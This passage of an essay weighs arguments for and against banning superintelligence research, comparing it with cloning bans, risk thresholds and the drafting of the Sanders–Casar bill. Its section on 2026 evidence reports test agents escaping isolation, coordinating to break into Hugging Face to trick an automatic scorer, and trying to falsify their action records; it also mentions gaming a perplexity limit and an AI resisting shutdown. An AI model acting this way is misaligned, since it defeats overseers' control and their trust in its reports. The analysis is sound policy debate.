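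In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI supply the factual premise for applying this argument to AI. They believe that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, everyone on Earth will die, including people who have never heard of the project. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* explains that they worked on alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI act in people's interests, and concluded that nobody really knows how to solve it. Casar was more cautious, saying in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", which puts freedom among the things the ban would protect.

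Even if the right to do research survives these arguments, supporters can still argue that it may be infringed to prevent a catastrophe. Few philosophers think that rights are absolute. Even Nozick, who came close to thinking so, allowed that it might be permissible to infringe a right to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", as Smith notes.

### What a 1% risk would mean

Suppose training a certain AI system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, more than the roughly 60 million people who die from all causes in a typical year.

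Liberal states already limit much smaller risks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published one such limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). When an activity imposes a risk on members of the public "in the wider interest of society", the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. A 1% risk is 100 times as high.

HSE's limit is annual, whereas the 1% in the example is a total, so the two are not directly comparable. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 0.1% a year, still ten times the limit. It would fall to the limit only if spread over a century. HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and says that they "rarely bite", mainly because public concern often rules out a project first and because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for instance,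 gas supply killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

HSE has a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely there more than once in 5,000 years. HSE designed this test for places such as chemical plants, and nobody should apply it mechanically to AI. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that could kill everyone would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years, which no one could show for any technology.

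The reasoning behind the individual limit matters more than the number. HSE says such limits rest on the premise that all individuals have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". A regulator may weigh an activity's benefits against its dangers if the risk is below the limit, but HSE would normally rule out an activity above it whatever the benefits, though it allows for exceptional cases. A developer therefore does not answer an objection to risk above the limit just by saying that superintelligence would make the world rich.

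A developer who wanted to buy people's consent to the risk would have to compensate them in advance. Ordinary liability insurance would not work, as *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* points out. An insurer would sell cover against the end of the world for very little, because it would never have to pay a claim. If everyone accepted $10,000 for a 1% chance of death, the bill would be $80 trillion, nearly eight times the total AI infrastructure spending that Thierer and Thielman expect through 2032. Many people would not consent at that price, or at any price.

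### If every risk counts

A defender of liberty can object that a right against risk would forbid far too much. Smith observes that making toast carries a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. If the neighbor has a right against all risk, nobody may make toast without permission, let alone drive or fly. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) argues that this problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can explain where the morally relevant threshold lies.

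The obvious fix, a right against only large risks, would allow some acts that seem plainly wrong. Suppose the right covers only risks above 1 in 500,000. A man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a single bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. If each revolver has six chambers, the risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but almost nobody would say he had treated the stranger with respect.

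A threshold on the risk to each person also ignores how many people are at risk. Smith takes an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbor. Dumping it in the river has a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If those risks are independent, the river gives a 64% chance of harming someone, yet a threshold between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 would allow him to use the river and not the pond.

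Research on dangerous pathogens can endanger many people in total while adding little to each person's risk. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Yet the average person's annual risk is only about 1 in 8 million, far below the 1 in a million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards as broadly acceptable. HSE says that the total risk to a population may be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low.

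McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that some risks require the consent of the person who bears them and others do not. His solution, as Smith explains it, is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can justify the infringement. However, even making toast imposes some risk on others, and if a reason as trivial as wanting toast can outweigh a right, rights seem to be worth very little.

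Smith would measure the relevant risk not only by probability but also by whether the harm would be a normal outcome of the action or would need some special explanation. If a toaster kills a neighbor, people will look for a cause, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a man fires a randomly chosen revolver at a stranger and the stranger dies, no special explanation is needed, since the bullet had to be somewhere. On this account, we have a right that others not expose us to death as a normal result of their actions, even when that result is improbable.

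Smith's test clarifies the dispute over AI but does not settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods, so on their view it would need no special explanation. Their critics think a long series of things would have to go wrong first. A well-run virus laboratory would probably pass the test, because a leak usually has an explanation, such as a torn glove or a failed filter. That result may be too lenient if the leak could kill millions, and Smith himself mentions that one could also recognize a right against high probabilities of harm.

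These puzzles all concern small risks. Anyone who imposes a 1% chance of death on 8 billion people exceeds every threshold discussed here, just as 150 miles an hour is too fast to drive even if nobody can say exactly where the limit should be. The paralysis problem counts only against banning research whose risk is tiny, so defenders of superintelligence need to argue that its risk is tiny or that something outweighs the risk.

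### People who die waiting

The harm from delay might outweigh the risk. If superintelligence would cure most diseases and slow aging, each year without it could mean nearly 60 million preventable deaths. A 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so bringing the cures forward by about 16 months would prevent as many deaths as the risk is expected to cause. This is a serious objection to a ban, and it uses the same arithmetic as the case for one.

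The result depends heavily on how likely the cures are. If the system has only a 10% chance of saving those lives, taking the risk is worthwhile only if it gains more than 13 years. Less dangerous AI might find many of the same cures, which would further reduce the benefit of superintelligence. The calculation also counts only people now alive, although extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

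Supporters of a ban can also refuse to weigh lives saved against lives lost. A dying patient may take an experimental drug that has a 1% chance of killing her. She may not put it in the water supply, even if it would save more people than it killed, because the other people who drank it would not have agreed to the risk. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more, and nobody proposes to ban it because of those deaths. But electricity's risk to each person is about 1 in a million a year, well under the limit, and the people who bear it mostly have electric light and heating themselves.

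The objection from delay is stronger against a permanent prohibition than against a pause. One can at least estimate the harm from a two-year pause. The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill has no end date, so if superintelligence could one day be made safe, the delay would continue to cause deaths after the bill's justification had gone. The Statement on Superintelligence is less open to this objection because it would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public approved.

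### Living at someone else's discretion

The risk argument depends on a probability that nobody has measured. A second argument for restriction depends much less on that probability, because it concerns who has power over whom.

An enslaved person with a kind master might be allowed to do almost anything, but he would still be unfree, because the master could change his mind. Republican philosophers, whose name comes from ancient Rome, not the American party, conclude that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) holds that free people can choose for themselves with the law's protection, regardless of what others would like them to do. Republicans call living at another person's discretion domination, even if that person never interferes.

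*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) extends this idea to risk. One of its examples is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tires. A car had nearly hit one man's ten-year-old son, and the man said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the wrong lies in the relationship between the company and the residents. The company could decide at will how safe the streets would be, without having to answer for it, and the residents had no say.

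AI developers seem to fit this description better than the car company did. The residents of Chandler could have moved, at some cost, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence. Sanders objected to letting a few "Big Tech oligarchs" decide what happens to everyone else. He and Casar pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up with their systems, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to back up the promise. A republican would add that if a company can withdraw its promise whenever it likes, the public still depends on the company's goodwill, even if the promise is sincere.

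This argument has its own version of the toaster problem, because if the mere ability to interfere makes other people unfree, then any large group that could band together already dominates everyone else. Maheshwari and Nyholm avoid this by treating domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how well laws and other safeguards protect people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the idea that non-domination should guide the law, and Pettit's paper responds to him.

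For the debate over bans, the more important difficulty is that the usual remedy for unchecked power is accountability. Inspections, liability, public consultation and licensing would all make developers answer to other people without a ban. These measures would also give officials the kind of power Thierer fears, and a defender of republican liberty has to worry about that too.

Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives a reason why checks might not be enough. He argues in *How to not build AGI* that artificial general intelligence would be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". The company that built it would soon lose control of it, so holding the company accountable would do little good. If he is right, domination becomes an argument for prohibition, though it remains an argument for strict regulation if developers can keep control of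 what they build. Aguirre would prohibit mainly a runaway to superintelligence, under a definition "as crisp as possible", and have strong institutions manage the general AI systems that already exist.

### Who should decide

Sanders's demand that the public determine the future of AI is a democratic argument. Reasonable people disagree about whether a 1% risk is real and whether the benefits would justify it. If no law addresses the question, developers decide for everyone. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than "the average food truck".

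*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents regulation as an international obligation of states, not only a choice for voters. It starts with the right to life, arguing that the other human rights depend on it. It also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the preferred way to advance human rights.

Mill would have been wary of the democratic argument on its own. He feared the tyranny of the majority at least as much as that of kings, and his harm principle limits voters as well as officials. If a majority's wish to decide were enough to justify a ban, a majority could also ban a religion or an unpopular theory. An American majority would also represent humanity poorly, since Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

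The argument is stronger when there is credible evidence of danger to others. Mill's principle then permits the state to act, and someone must decide how much risk is too much. A developer has no special authority to decide that for other people, and has a financial interest in the answer. An elected legislature is a better judge, even though most of the world cannot vote in its elections.

### The burden of proof

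In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Reason, 2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Neil Chilson calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. He writes that they instead offer a "daisy chain of thought experiments". His objection applies the presumption of liberty, which requires people who want a ban to prove the danger, and he thinks they have not done so.

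Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that they do not need to prove anything so extraordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but the risk argument requires only a serious chance of it. A reader who thought their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 95% likely to be wrong would still face a 5% risk, which is 500 times HSE's annual limit. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes a similar position. In an endorsement on the book's website, on the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he writes that he is skeptical that AI is heading toward human extinction but favors prudent steps against the worst outcomes.

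The opponent's best answer is that anyone can make up a number for anything. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Suppose a moderate skeptic puts the chance that alignment fails at 1 in 5, the chance that a misaligned system would win at 1 in 10, and the chance that nothing else changes the outcome first at 1 in 2, which multiply to 1%. Another skeptic could halve or double any of these figures, and no experiment would show who was right. Mill spoke of a *definite* risk. The risk from a chemical plant is definite in that engineers have records of how often valves and tanks fail, and the risk from misaligned AI is not definite in that way.

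Not knowing the probability of a catastrophe does not show that it is low. Someone who finds a revolver and does not know whether it is loaded may not fire it at a stranger to find out. For that reason, liberal societies do not always require those who want a restriction to justify it. A drug company must show that a new medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, because the company has the data and a mistake could kill people who trusted it. Both reasons apply to frontier AI. But a drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers, while a trial of superintelligence could not be limited to volunteers. Requiring developers to prove it safe first could therefore amount to a permanent ban.

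A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof between supporters of a ban and developers. Supporters should have to describe how the research could cause mass death, give evidence that some of the steps really happen, and explain why a milder rule would not prevent the rest. They should also define what they are forbidding clearly enough for people to obey, which the Sanders–Casar bill does not do well. If they do all this, developers should have to show people they do not employ that the remaining risk is below a stated limit. This rule keeps the presumption of liberty, but opponents of a ban could no longer meet the developers' part of the burden by calling the danger speculative.

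### The evidence from 2026

New evidence about controlling AI comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

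OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another while they worked on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents managed to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. According to early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions and had some small successes.

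METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact its private information, though METR says the redactions removed little that mattered to its conclusions. METR also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

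Nobody died, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents meant to hurt anyone. An opponent of a ban can fairly say that the agents were trying to pass a test, that OpenAI had left a gap in its isolation, and that better isolation is the natural remedy. A supporter can reply that the episode is alarming because the goal was so trivial. Hundreds of agents cooperated to break into another company's systems for a better score, and according to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The incident is a partial answer to Lawfare's question about alignment, because a leading developer could not reliably make its agents follow their instructions. It is little evidence of whether such agents could defeat humanity.

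The best evidence on how much time remains is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do the research, though AI was still mostly assisting people, not yet working alone. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but had little confidence in that finding.

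The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. A twelvefold gain in individual output is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in the pace of progress, unless much of the extra work matters little or something else is slowing the company down.

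Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but a company that withholds the best evidence about a danger cannot reasonably insist that critics prove the danger before anyone restrains the company.

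Forecasts have moved in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that its AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI starts improving itself that quickly, everyone will probably die, though he allows that it may go well. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Such extrapolations assume that a recent trend will continue, and developing powerful AI sooner does not by itself make it lethal.

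The people closest to the technology disagree about how to respond. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A slowdown is less drastic than a ban, but companies that would profit from speed have little reason to invent a danger that might cost them money. A cynic could answer that these companies also advertise the power of their products by warning about them.

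Chilson's complaint about thought experiments was more persuasive before July. We now have direct evidence that agents can escape their developers' restrictions and work together to deceive an evaluator, and fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. That this could lead to mass death is still an inference, and the 1% in the worked example is still an illustration. Under the divided burden described above, supporters of restriction have now shown enough to make developers answer for the risk, but they have not yet shown that only a permanent ban would reduce it enough.

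### Why moral offense gets less support

The same reasoning gives much weaker support to a ban on human cloning. A couple who had a cloned child would not endanger bystanders, and cloning could not spread by accident as a disease can. The practice may deeply upset people who find it repugnant, but Mill would not count their distress as harm. If he did, any practice that enough people hated would lose its protection.

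Reproductive cloning endangers the child. The scientists who made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb, and no responsible doctor would offer those odds to a patient. A follower of Mill can accept this danger as a reason to halt reproductive cloning, but only until the technique is safe. The same reason does not apply to therapeutic cloning, where the harm principle supports a ban only if the embryo already counts as a person.

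The argument from domination has a little more force against cloning, since the parents of a cloned child would choose its entire genome without its consent. But parents already have enormous power over their children, and the law mostly restricts how they use it. The democratic argument applies poorly to cloning, for the reason Mill gave. A legislature has good authority to decide how much danger the public should bear, but much less to decide which kinds of family the public should have to accept.

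Some other life-science research is more like developing superintelligence than like cloning, because it exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to. Making a flu virus more contagious is an example. The harm principle could justify banning that experiment if the risk were large enough and no milder rule would contain it. The House cloning bill, which would have imprisoned people for making an embryo in a dish, needed a different justification.

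## The argument that bans are imprudent

A legislature can have the right to forbid a line of research and still be unwise to do so. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Lynda Pope argued this in their 2009 paper "The Problems with Forbidding Science". They considered it highly uncertain whether the US Constitution protects research, so they set that question aside and asked what tends to go wrong when legislators prohibit a kind of science. Of the five problems they listed, one is that researchers can move abroad, which depends on how well governments cooperate. The other four would remain even if every country passed the same law: legislators define the research badly, nobody can foresee what it would have led to, the law outlasts the science behind it, and narrow interests shape what the law forbids.

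### Outlawing twins by accident

After the birth of Dolly, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills to ban human cloning. The bills defined it in at least 14 ways, according to Marchant and Pope, who relied largely on work by the legal scholar Henry Greely. Some bills would have prohibited the cloning of any person, cell or molecule. Biologists copy cells and molecules every day, for instance when they grow bacteria to manufacture insulin, so such a law would have made most of biotechnology a crime.

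Bills in five states, including New York and Tennessee, defined cloning as creating a human being from the cells of a genetically identical one "through asexual reproduction". Read literally, this definition could cover identical twins, which arise when a single early embryo splits in two. No prosecutor would have charged the parents, but fertility clinics would have had reason to worry, because their procedures slightly raise the odds of identical twins. The definition also poorly described the method the bills were meant to ban. Marchant and Pope point out that it describes growing a plant from a cutting better than it describes the method that produced Dolly, in which scientists put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg.

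Better drafting can fix mistakes like these. The federal bill that the House passed in 2001 defined cloning as the transfer of a nucleus into an egg, so it did not cover twins. But a definition tied to one technique goes out of date when scientists find another. Since 2023 several laboratories have grown embryo-like structures from stem cells without an egg, and the 2001 definition would not have covered them. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist David Baltimore thought it would be impossible to devise controls that cut off an area of fundamental research.

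### Discoveries nobody was looking for

In 1889 two German scientists studying digestion experimented on the pancreas, and their work eventually led to insulin. In the 1960s few people expected research on certain bacterial enzymes to have much practical use, but those enzymes turned out to cut DNA at known points, and modern biotechnology depends on them. Marchant and Pope conclude that a ban may prevent far more benefits than anyone can foresee when it passes. It might even stop research that would protect people from the danger that prompted it, since biologists use much the same methods to develop vaccines as a terrorist would use to make a germ more deadly.

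Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had taken this argument further in 2000 in his MIT Technology Review reply to Bill Joy. In 1963 he and his colleagues built computers that many people could use at once, to spread the $2 million cost of a processor. The Pentagon started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of each asking for a new one. Both projects mattered mainly because they let people share information, which was not why anyone had paid for them. Dertouzos doubted that hindsight helps much either, and asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. He thought that if people cannot settle that about an invention they have lived with for generations, they have no hope of judging one that does not exist yet.

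In the same essay, Dertouzos predicted that faster chips would not make machines smarter, and wrote that nobody could see the critical technologies for intelligent machines on the horizon. Much of the progress in AI since then has come from training larger models on faster chips. His mistake supports his general point about prediction, but it also shows that expecting no danger is also a forecast. He did want people to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which assumes that they would recognize the danger in time.

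Supporters of bans reply that surprises can also be bad. Marchant and Pope themselves mention Australian researchers who reported in 2001 that, while modifying the mousepox virus, they had unintentionally made a strain that could overcome vaccination. Other scientists worried that someone could do the same to smallpox. Ian Wilmut's team wanted sheep that would produce medicines in their milk, but in creating Dolly it also took a large, unplanned step toward human cloning.

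Whether unpredictability counts for or against a ban depends on whether people can discard a bad result. Suppose a line of research is equally likely to produce something that does 10 units of good or something that does 10 units of harm. If society can adopt the good result and discard the bad one, the research is worth 5 units on average. If nobody can discard the bad result, the average is zero, and if that result would do 100 units of harm, the average is a loss of 45. Most science is close to the first case. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that fails, for example. The mousepox result is harder to discard, since nobody can unpublish it, and a superintelligence that resisted being shut down might be impossible to discard. So Dertouzos had a good argument for leaving most research alone, but it is weakest for the self-replicating technologies that worried Joy.

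### A rule about food additives

In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which prohibited any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time scientists thought that carcinogens were rare and that manufacturers could keep them out of food entirely. They soon learned that about half of all chemicals may cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of such chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt additives whose risk was trivial, but the courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change the law.

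Congress did not change the clause until 1996, 38 years after adopting it, and then mainly for pesticide residues. In January 2025 the FDA cited the clause when it withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3, although the agency did not think the evidence showed a danger to people.

Marchant and Pope attribute such delays to how Congress works. It takes up a subject when headlines and political opportunity briefly coincide, and may not return to it for decades. Members who agree that a law is obsolete may still disagree about what should replace it. Regulators have also slowed down, because they have to produce more and more analysis to get a rule past the courts.

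Supporters of an AI ban can accept all this and still think that inertia is the lesser evil. The Delaney Clause deprived food companies of some useful ingredients, but Congress could have relaxed it at any time. If Congress permits superintelligence and it kills everyone, the mistake can't be corrected. This reply is good when the harm is irreversible and reasonably likely. It is a much weaker defense of a ban on cloning, because a legislature could act after the first bad outcomes. It also doesn't account for patients who would die during an unnecessary delay, whose deaths are also irreversible.

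Inertia can also be a reason to legislate sooner. If Congress pays attention to AI only once in a generation, someone who fears superintelligence has reason to ask for a strong law while members are interested, rather than trust them to return to the issue when the danger is clearer.

An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the ban, but deadlock would then end it by default, perhaps when it was most needed. Sanders and Casar tied the end of their pause to staffing the new department instead of to a date, so a president or a Senate that wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty. This worry is realistic, since the Federal Election Commission has gone long periods without enough members to vote.

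### Who gains from a ban

Almost everyone in Congress wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning in 2001. No federal ban passed, largely because members who also wanted to outlaw therapeutic cloning would not accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone. Marchant and Pope see this as evidence that factions distort decisions about science. They also describe how members of Congress attacked federal grants for research on sexuality that had passed peer review. It later emerged that the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative advocacy group, had compiled the list of studies they objected to.

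Critics of bans argue that research is easy for politicians to attack because its benefits are uncertain and may be decades away. Few voters will defend a particular project, while a politician who attacks it gets credit at once. Moral opinion can also change faster than the law. Many people once objected to heart transplants and in vitro fertilization, which hardly anyone would now ban.

The politics of AI are different because the research has rich and powerful defenders. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A company with political allies in Washington would be more likely to seek an exemption, or a licensing rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, than to go undefended. Opinion within the industry is also divided. The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of AI companies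 had endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

Legislators face the same temptation to pass symbolic laws on AI as on life-science research. Sponsors who do not expect a bill to become law have less reason to define its terms carefully.

### What the AI bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary applied the term to any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have used his remark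 as evidence that OpenAI was already selling a superintelligence.

The version introduced on September 23 is narrower. A system must now *exceed* human performance, and in *most* domains or tasks. The bill keeps the alternative test for systems that could disempower humanity. The revision shows that sponsors can correct a definition quickly before a bill passes, but the new wording is still ambiguous. There is no agreed list of domains. A model might also beat the average person at 70 of 100 tasks and the best specialist at only 20, so its legality would depend on which of them the court used for comparison.

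The list of six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal, causes more trouble. It includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason uses the sponsors' own words against this list. In their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders and Casar warn that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so if the sponsors are right, they would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built and that many people use. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research,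 but notes that a system that *automates* research would be banned whatever its speed.

The criticism is largely right, but part of what it describes is deliberate. Casar said in the same release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities such as developing new AI in place of humans. He evidently wants to outlaw some current systems, so objections to that are to his policy rather than his drafting.

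It is harder to believe that he meant to ban everything the list covers. He has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so if the trait of deceiving humans is read literally, keeping a language model on a laptop could be a crime. This is the same kind of mistake as the ban on twins. The sponsors could correct it by specifying a test, such as whether, and how often, a system deceives its operators about what it is doing.

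Federal AI bills have also begun to differ from one another, as the state cloning bills did. According to Congress Docket's summary, the 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can operate autonomously for a long time. The bill's threshold for "advanced" AI is 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure.

### Measuring capability with one number

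A numerical limit would be easier to apply than a phrase like "most domains". For example, a law or an agreement among companies could forbid any model that scores better than a set limit on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. Suppose the model predicted two words and gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

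A limit on perplexity would be easy to game. A company could train a model to do slightly worse on the kind of text used in the test without making it worse at anything else. The limit would also miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into it while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary text.

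A perplexity limit would therefore have the opposite fault to the list of precursor traits. An inspector could easily check whether a model had crossed it, but a dangerous model might stay within it. Companies that had adopted the limit voluntarily could replace it as soon as they saw it failing. If Congress had written it into a criminal statute, they might have to wait as long as the food industry did.

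### Leaving the definitions to an agency

Supporters of bans would address the drafting problem by letting experts keep the definitions up to date. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for yearly adjustment of its training-compute threshold and for a board of scientists to advise the new department.

The compute threshold needs adjusting. If better methods cut the computation required for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years and would fall below a fixed threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal are more cautious about delegating the power to make such changes. Their bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it. This keeps elected officials in charge, but the definition could become outdated, as the Delaney Clause did.

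An agency can update only what Congress lets it update. The FDA had many experts who understood that the Delaney Clause was obsolete, but the courts still held the agency to its text. The Sanders–Casar bill puts its definition of superintelligence and its six precursor traits into the statute, and those are the terms most likely to become outdated. The department also could not count on judges to accept its reading of a vague phrase, because the Supreme Court told courts in 2024 not to defer to agencies about what an ambiguous statute means. Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

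Sanders and Casar could redraft the bill to do that, but that would raise a different objection. People who face 20 years in prison should be able to find out in advance what is illegal, and an official who can redefine the crime every year has the kind of discretion Thierer warns about. One compromise would be to let the department revise its definitions freely but reserve prison for those who defy a published rule or a direct order. A company that accidentally crossed an unclear limit would then get an order to stop, and its managers would risk prison only if they ignored it.

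### What to do instead

Marchant and Pope propose several measures milder than a ban. The government could control dangerous applications and leave the research alone, as it does with cars, firearms and dynamite. When the findings themselves are dangerous, scientists could limit what they publish. For other cases, they put most of their hope in codes of conduct that scientists write for themselves. In 2005, for example, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, issued guidelines that discouraged putting human embryonic stem cells into the brains of primates. Such a code is easier to amend than a statute. It can also restrain scientists who go abroad, since colleagues everywhere will hear about a serious breach.

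These tools work less well for AI than for biology. The nearest equivalent to withholding a pathogen's genome is withholding a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. That prevents some misuse by outsiders, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI's tests. Controls on applications depend on a person deciding how to use the technology, and the fear about superintelligence is that it would act without human direction.

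Codes of conduct depend on researchers' independence. Marchant and Pope acknowledged critics who thought commercial pressure had already weakened self-regulation in biotechnology, but replied that most scientists still wanted to do the right thing. Many AI researchers probably do too, but those at the frontier mostly work for companies racing one another. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

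Monitoring may be a more promising alternative. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, track how far AI is being used to develop better AI. The proposal responds to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Monitoring does not stop anyone, but it would provide the measurements needed to write a narrow ban, and little would be lost if the danger turned out to be small.

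### How far the two sides agree

Marchant and Pope would reserve legal prohibition for "the most severe and unavoidable risks" and keep any ban as narrow as possible. They also write that risks to the survival of the species make a "new and compelling case" for restricting some research, which is close to what Joy had argued.

On superintelligence, Marchant and Pope share a principle with supporters of a ban and differ mostly over how to apply it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the risk could hardly be more severe, and it is unavoidable once somebody builds the system, because no inspector or court could correct the mistake afterward. Someone who applies the principle and accepts those premises should support some kind of prohibition and dispute only its wording. A person who instead thinks audits, codes and monitoring could contain the risk should oppose even a well-drafted ban, but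 might still favor an international agreement, as Brendan Steinhauser does. Three weeks before he declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China.

People agree less about research that some oppose for moral reasons. Marchant and Pope concede that controlling its applications cannot satisfy someone who objects to the research itself, but they would still rather discourage it through professional norms than prosecute the scientists. Someone who believes that destroying an embryo is killing will not accept a code of conduct as a substitute for a law against it.

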